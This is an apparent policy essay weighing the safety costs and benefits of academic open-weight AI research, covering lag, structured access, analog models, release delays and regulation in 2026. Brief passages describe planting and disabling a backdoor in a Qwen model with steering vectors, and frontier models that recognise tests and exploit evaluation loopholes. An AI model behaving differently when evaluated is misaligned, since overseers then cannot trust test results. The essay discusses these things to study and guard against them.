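*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026) makes this case most fully. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and understands why people want to limit access to advanced AI. But he argues that limiting access lets a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and what they may study. He cites a policy under which Anthropic could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to a private company's belief that the decision was its to make, and he argues that good intentions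 are not a system of governance.

He also argues that "safety is error correction". Medicine and aviation became safer, he says, because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions and find faults. He concludes that if advanced AI might endanger everyone, more of the best researchers should be able to study it without joining a secretive company. He proposes a research commons shared by universities, companies and public bodies, with frontier-scale compute and access to the best models. He doesn't expect it to match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that having fewer resources will push its researchers towards ideas those companies have missed, including new alignment methods.

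Others share parts of this view. Lambert told the Harvard class that people want open models partly because they doubt that any one group can govern the technology safely. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) supports a call by the Open Forum for AI, a group of universities and nonprofits led by Carnegie Mellon University, for more American open models. Its reasons are competition, local control and lower costs, which are arguments against monopoly but don't directly concern safety.

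Concentration of power is a real danger that the racing game leaves out. The winner in that game either causes a disaster or succeeds, and only enmity reflects the possibility that some people might suffer from its success. A company or government that controlled the only extremely capable AI could do enormous harm even if the system worked perfectly. Bostrom recognised this and accepted that openness makes such an outcome less likely. On balance, he still thought openness about science and code increased the risk of a permanent catastrophe, partly because many independent developers would find it harder to agree on limits.

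But academic projects at their present size do little to prevent concentration. Universities have too little compute to stop a company from dominating the industry, and Alibaba's free models put much more pressure on that company's prices than academic models do. Academics can reduce concentration in another way, by maintaining a group of experts who understand large models and aren't paid by a company. Governments need such experts to check what companies tell them.

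The comparison with aviation also has limits. Accident investigators examine the aircraft that crashed, and a smaller aircraft built by a university would often be a poor substitute. Similarly, outsiders need access to Claude or GPT to correct errors in them. Amodei has proposed putting independent evaluators inside companies with roughly the access that employees have. These evaluators could find such errors without spreading weights or methods, but open research is better suited to finding errors in ideas that all the companies share. Aviation also learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people at a time, and a field can't learn this way if its first serious mistake is irreversible.

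Academics also have a stake in this debate. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writes that they cheer for open models because these are "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)". Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, finds self-interest almost everywhere. Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Nvidia sells more chips when many companies train models. Artzi still thinks a variety of models could reduce concentration and keep everyone from thinking the same way. A professor who benefits from cheap access to models can still be right about concentration, but there is reason to ask for evidence when the same professor says that openness is also safer.

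### What open work would do to a slowdown

The racing argument becomes more pressing if leading companies deliberately slow down. In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers used the time for alignment. In November he proposed a law that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which nobody could use a much more capable new model to improve future frontier models (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he fears authoritarian governments would build advanced AI first.

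Followers outside the agreement could use that time to catch up. If they continue at their normal speed, the time until they draw level is

T = L / (1 + a − v)

where L is the leader's head start in months, v is the leader's speed as a fraction of normal, and a is the extra speed that open academic work gives the followers. Take L as eight months, the lag that the US government estimated for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026. If the leaders stop completely and academic work adds nothing, the followers draw level after eight months. If academic work makes them 5% faster, they need 7.6 months, and the slowdown loses about 12 days.

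The same 5% boost has a larger effect if the leaders slow down without stopping, because the followers then gain on them more slowly. If the leaders continue at half speed, the boost shortens the time the followers need to catch up from 16 months to 14.5. At three quarters of normal speed, the time falls from 32 months to 27. Amodei wants to slow progress without stopping it, so his plan is closer to these cases than to a complete stop.

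The 5% is an illustration. DeepSeek's record suggests that the real figure is small today, since most of its methods came from companies, including DeepSeek itself. But a slowdown could raise the figure. If companies agreed to stop looking for new methods, defenders of academic publishing could no longer argue, as they often do, that a company would soon have found the same method anyway. Universities would then produce a larger share of the new methods, and each of theirs would arrive earlier than it otherwise would have.

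Followers may also slow down when the leaders do. Some developers of open-weight models may have trained them on the answers of closed models, although Artzi notes that people dispute how much. Developers who depend on this will struggle to pass a leader that stops releasing better models. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supports bills for this purpose, including one on the security of AI chips. If compute is the main limit on Chinese developers, academic methods that save compute make those controls less effective.

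Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept it up. These are median results from an uncertain model, but they show how little time is at stake. A publication that moved the strongest followers forward by two weeks would shrink the leaders' lead as much as Anthropic's wait does.

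Who controls the pace also matters. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous, but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic is currently winning. Independent academics could help judge whether companies are using the extra time for safety, and they can do so without publishing faster ways to train models.

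Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and so would probably require a deal with China. He favours limits on the compute that developers may use for AI research. Under such a limit, a published method that halved the compute needed for training would let every developer do twice as much training with the same allowance. Alignment experiments like those of Tice and colleagues take so little compute that they could continue under quite a strict limit.

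## When a given project helps on balance

Funders and research groups usually decide whether to support a particular project rather than whether academia as a whole should study scaling. Much depends on how far the project's model will trail the frontier. A model far behind is nearly harmless but may teach researchers little about the systems they worry about, while a closer one teaches more but is more dangerous to release.

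### How quickly ability falls with lag

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If H₀ is the frontier's horizon and L is a model's lag in months, the model's own horizon is

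H = H₀ × 2^(−L/3.6)

| Lag | Share of the frontier's horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27 hours |
| 4 months | 46% | 12.5 hours |
| 8 months | 21% | 5.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10% | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 1% | 16 minutes |

The last row is probably too low, because progress used to be slower. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and reaching 27 hours in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months on average. At that rate, a model one year behind would handle tasks about a seventh as long as the frontier's, rather than a tenth. The comparison is rough because METR has since moved to harder tasks.

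A constant lag delays danger but does not remove it. A project that stays one year behind will reach the leaders' current 27 hours in November 2027, and each dangerous level of ability a year after they do.

### Whether there is a useful middle range

The choice of lag matters only if benefit and danger fall at different rates. Suppose the benefit to safety research is b for a model at the frontier and halves with every β months of lag, while the danger starts at d and halves every δ months. Then

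net effect = b × 2^(−L/β) − d × 2^(−L/δ)

If β and δ are equal, lag changes the size of the net effect but not its sign, so a project that does harm at the frontier does less harm further back. For a middle range of lags to be useful, danger must fall faster than benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that danger at the frontier is four times the benefit, and that danger halves with every 4 months of lag and benefit with every 12. The project then does net harm at any lag under 12 months, does the most good at about 21 months, and becomes less useful after that.

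A model that lags behind the frontier isn't always much less dangerous. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by six months to a year. Yet in August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. This may be partly because the test no longer separated good models, since the best ones scored within five points of the estimate for human experts. The danger from hacking probably falls faster with lag, because a long attack takes many steps in a row and the length of the tasks a model can complete shrinks quickly.

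The benefit also falls unevenly as research lags further behind the frontier. A lag of several years barely reduces the value of experiments that change a model's training text, but it makes most tests of safeguards nearly worthless.

For misuse, an academic model's lag behind the best open-weight model matters more than its lag behind the frontier. If the best open-weight models are eight months behind the frontier, an academic model that is twelve months behind gives attackers almost nothing new. So a project today can probably do useful research without adding much misuse risk if a model eight or more months behind can answer its question, the answer also holds for stronger models, and the academic model doesn't lead in some dangerous specialty. This isn't possible for a question that needs a more capable model, at least if the project publishes its weights.

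This range exists mostly because companies keep releasing weights. If they stopped, the best open-weight model would fall another month behind the frontier every month. After a year it would be 20 months behind, and an academic model that stayed 12 months behind the frontier would be 8 months ahead of the open-weight model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore uses a questionable baseline when it sets precautions by comparing an open release's capability with that of closed models. It reserves the most intensive testing, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open releases that surpass the closed frontier. A model three months behind that frontier would not face the strictest requirements, even though it would be five months ahead of any model an attacker could already download.

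### Three hypothetical projects

The same calculation can be applied to very different projects:

score = p × B − S − M

Here p is the chance that a project's findings hold for frontier models and that developers use them, and B is the value to safety if both happen. S is the harm from spillover and racing, and M is the harm from misuse of the weights. The numbers in the table are all invented to show how the verdicts depend on the assumptions.

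| Project | p × B | S | M | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 7B model retrained 20 times with altered data | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.2 | 0 | +2.8 |
| A near-frontier model with everything published | 0.6 × 40 = 24 | 15 | 30 | −21 |
| A new efficiency method tested at small scale | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 5 | 0 | −4 |

The first project trains 20 versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens each, using a recipe that is already public. By C ≈ 6ND, the 20 runs take 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in total, about a twentieth of the compute for Marin's largest run. The weights are no use to an attacker who can download Qwen. Whether the project helps on balance depends on p, because OpenAI's disappointing test of *Alignment Pretraining* showed that findings from small models can fail to carry over. But the score is positive unless p is below 2%. If the findings don't transfer, the project wastes money and researchers'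 time, which they could have spent on stronger models, but it does little harm.

No university can currently afford the near-frontier project. Suppose that its model is three months behind the frontier and five months ahead of the best open-weight model, and that the team publishes the weights, data, code and logs. Assume also that misuse does 6 units of harm for each month until someone else would have released an equal model, so M is 6 × 5 = 30. If a company were going to release an equal model after one month, M would be 6 and the score would be +3. A six-week wait would bring the score to zero. Doubling the value assigned to open study of such a model would also raise the score to +3, even with the five-month wait.

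The efficiency method, which halves the compute needed for training, scores below zero. It looks like the safest of the three projects because the team tests it on small models and releases no useful weights. But it helps safety mainly by reducing the compute that experiments need, and it does the same for everyone else's training. The table assumes that followers get the method five months sooner than they otherwise would, and it subtracts one unit for each month. If they would have found it within a month anyway, the project scores zero, and if they already have it, publication helps slightly. As in the earlier example of two developers, the result depends on who lacks the method, which a university usually can't find out.

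Most of the second project's harm comes from publishing, and much of its benefit comes from studying the model. Several arrangements are meant to separate the studying from the publishing.

### Structured access

Structured access lets outsiders study a model under set conditions without getting a copy of its weights. It ranges from ordinary interface access to arrangements that let researchers fine-tune the model and read its internal states. If hosting the near-frontier model this way lowered M from 30 to 1, and keeping its recipe private lowered S from 15 to 5, the project could lose three quarters of its benefit and still break even.

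A university can host its own model, but it must pay for chips and staff for as long as anyone wants access. Stanford closed the public demonstration of Alpaca after eight days, partly because of the cost. More often, academics rely on companies for access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes offering researchers access to advanced AI in September 2026, six of them run by AI companies. The programmes mostly grant credits or user accounts. Anthropic, for example, has announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for verified scientific groups. Such grants make prompting cheaper but don't give researchers the training data or checkpoints needed for controlled experiments.

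The terms are often vague as well. Six of the ten programmes didn't state how long access would last, and seven reported no measure of whether researchers used it or what resulted. Lavinda tracked her own award of a 25-seat workspace. Her university required a review even of free AI tools, so she requested one, received an automatic ticket, and had heard nothing else after 18 days. One case can't show how common such delays are, but a company could have counted those 25 seats as access granted while no team was using them.

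Outside evaluators sometimes get much deeper access, on terms that limit what they can publish. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and describe which findings depended on the missing evidence.

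Structured access worked as intended here, since METR learned a good deal and Anthropic's rivals learned little. But it gives up much of what makes academic research valuable. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, and they can't tell which redactions protected the public and which mainly protected Anthropic's lead.

Access can also disappear without warning. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The government later reversed its decision on Fable 5. Any experiment that depended on either model would have stopped that evening, while one running on a downloaded copy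 of Qwen would have continued.

### Analog models

Another proposal, from *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025), is that governments require companies to give researchers a small "analog" of each frontier model. An analog would have between 0.5% and 5% of the frontier model's parameters. The company would train it on the same data with the same objectives, then distil the frontier model into it by training it to imitate the larger model's output. The company would publish the analog's weights and training scripts, along with a general description of the data, within one to three months of deploying the frontier model.

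Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, estimate that an 8-billion-parameter analog would cost $92,759, of which $70,053 pays for 5,700 chip-hours of training. That seems much too low for a model that has to learn from the same data as the larger model. If the chips are Nvidia H100s running at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 5,700 hours gives 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, enough for roughly 170 billion tokens. Training on 18 trillion tokens, as Marin did, would take about 100 times as long and cost around $7 million. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could still easily afford this.

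Whether findings transfer from the analog to the frontier model is much less certain. The proposal relies partly on co-author Narmeen Oozeer's work on steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's internal state that change its behaviour. Oozeer's team planted a back door in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and found a vector that disabled it. They translated the vector for use in models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, where the back door's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. Another group moved vectors from models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

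These results are encouraging, but the largest jump in size was eightfold. An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the model it represents, and some behaviours that worry safety researchers may not appear in it. A company could also follow every rule and release an analog that behaves well even though the large model doesn't.

Analogs would tell researchers more about a particular company's models than an academic model can. They would be less useful for controlled experiments, because a general description of the training data isn't enough to retrain the model with one part of the data removed. They would also spread some capability, because distillation can make a small model unusually strong for its size and anyone could build on the weights. The proposal includes a security review before release, but its supporters promise faster AI progress through open source, which is a drawback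 for anyone who thinks progress is already too fast.

### Delaying a release

A developer can delay publishing weights and use the time to help defenders prepare. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, worked out when this is likely to succeed. Suppose that selected defenders, such as the makers of widely used software, get the model first. They gain a head start only if they put protections in place before capable attackers obtain a similar model elsewhere and before the public release. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the delay is τ years, then

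P(head start) = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline example, defenders need about five months on average and attackers just over a year. A one-year delay gives defenders a head start 70% of the time, compared with 42% for a three-month delay. If defenders need two years and attackers only three months, a one-year delay gives defenders a head start 11% of the time, and even an indefinite delay would barely raise that figure.

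Withholding a model can also reduce ordinary defenders' expected access more than that of capable attackers. In the baseline example, capable attackers have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders, who have fewer ways to get one. But opportunistic criminals have almost no other way to get such a model, so releasing it gives them nearly its full value.

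Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, permanently controlled access in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities. The share for controlled access rose to 32.3% when Commey widened the ranges of the assumptions and fell to 7.7% when he narrowed them. The model begins after training is complete and treats the release of data and code as fixed, so it leaves out the spillover of training methods.

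An academic team could get much of the benefit from a simpler rule. The team would withhold its weights until a company had released a model at least as good in every dangerous specialty. In the near-frontier example, this would reduce the harm from misuse to almost nothing and delay the release by about five months, during which the team could run its own experiments and host other people's. The plan would fail if the weights leaked, as LLaMA's did within about a week of its release. It would also fail if companies stopped releasing models, because the wait might then never end.

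*Beyond the Binary* suggests another way to end such a wait: tie release to concrete, testable safety criteria and defer it when a model doesn't meet them. But testing is becoming less dependable. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Delaying the weights also doesn't limit spillover if the team publishes its recipe and logs during the run, as Marin does.

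### Filtering data and reviewing publications

Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training text lets a team release weights with less risk of misuse. *Deep Ignorance* showed that this can work for biology, unless an attacker supplies the missing information in a prompt. Filtering would be harder to apply to hacking, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing it.

Full openness can also weaken the protection a filter provides. If a project publishes the documents it removed, it gives attackers a ready-made collection for retraining the model. If it publishes only the filter, anyone who runs it over the same public text will recover most of those documents. Disclosing less about the filter preserves more of the protection but makes the filter harder for outsiders to check.

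Of these arrangements, only review before publication deals directly with training methods. A panel would read a paper or release plan and decide whether to approve it, delay it or remove some details. It could ask Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about each project, such as whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway. For the hypothetical efficiency method, the panel might hold back the paper but let safety groups use the code privately.

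The panel would need to know which developers already have the method. Only companies know that, and a company's reviewer would have a commercial reason to favour secrecy. Anthropic's redactions of METR's assessment raise the same difficulty, since slowing rivals serves both safety and profit. Review also fits poorly with open development, where outsiders see results as soon as the team does. A project like Marin could agree in advance to withhold a few kinds of result, such as an unexpectedly large efficiency gain, and publish the rest as usual. A rival group could still discover and publish the same result, so the panel would have much more effect if conferences and funders adopted it together.

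### Public compute for safety research

Governments can also influence which projects happen by funding them. The compute for Marin's largest run would train a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens about 420 times, enough for 70 experiments with six runs each. With even a small share of that compute, Tice and colleagues could have repeated each run several times.

Public money is especially useful where companies have little reason to spend their own. Casper and colleagues point out that private developers currently have limited incentives to research strong safeguards for frontier open-weight models. A university could do that research on models that are already public, and doing so would add almost nothing to AI capabilities.

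Only one of the ten programmes in Lavinda's study was public, the US National AI Research Resource pilot, which allocates computing time. Public funders also seldom attach conditions. Lavinda cites Bateyko and Levy's review of more than 40,000 US federal funding notices, which found that agencies promoted AI but rarely used grant terms to govern what happened afterwards.

Without conditions, public compute could easily go to the wrong projects. Chips that run alignment experiments can also test faster optimizers, and applicants can describe almost any improvement to a model as a safety benefit. A funder could require applicants to name the safety question in advance, explain why they can't answer it using existing open-weight models, and agree on terms for releasing any model that might lead the field. The last condition would matter most for a public cluster of the size Konwinski wants,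 which would let academics seriously attempt the near-frontier project.

### Rules on open weights in late 2026

American rules leave most of these decisions to the projects themselves. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, created a voluntary review of powerful new models before release, and the White House completed the framework in August. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cited three people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. The Chinese news agency Xinhua adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that developers would submit only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open ones might face review later if they made a breakthrough.

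Few outsiders can check these accounts. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the White House had shown the framework to selected companies, largely leaving out smaller and open-source developers, and that more than 25 organisations had asked for its publication. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. An academic team therefore can't find out what level of ability would end its exemption.

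If the reports are accurate, the government would test closed models but exempt open-weight ones. The exemption is reasonable for a model like Marin's 32B, which trailed Qwen, but hard to justify for an open-weight model that leads in hacking ability, because nobody can recall it after release, while a developer can withdraw a closed model.

The review may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence suggests that the government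 could act against an open release as abruptly as it did against Anthropic.

Export controls work best when someone can refuse access. Anthropic could switch its models off because it ran them. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, so controls can help only at the right chokepoints. A government would have to act before publication, or limit something that users of the weights still need, such as chips. It also can't control what other countries release. The day after the order to Anthropic, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as a response to the American controls. The order may have influenced the timing and marketing, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before it.

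The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to assess risks, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Regulators gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Apertus took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training Marin's largest model took 2.5 × 10²⁴, so both are below the threshold, but a successor to Apertus trained with twice the compute would exceed it.

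China already requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers a model to the public, and developers had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. China might also restrict exports of AI technology. Such a rule could sensibly exempt models and papers that are already public, since a state can't recall them, but it could still give the government a say over new releases, including those from universities such as Tsinghua. If China held back its strongest open-weight models, academic models from other countries would be closer to the best models anyone can download.

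American policy could also change. Just Security has published criticism of a proposal to restrict open-weight releases by American developers, and Dille (2026) reported on December 2, in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying Congress to keep such models available. A rule against all open-weight releases would block Olmo and Marin along with the strongest company models, even though Olmo and Marin don't add much to what attackers can already download. A rule that applied only to models more dangerous than those already public would not affect either project until it caught up with those public models.
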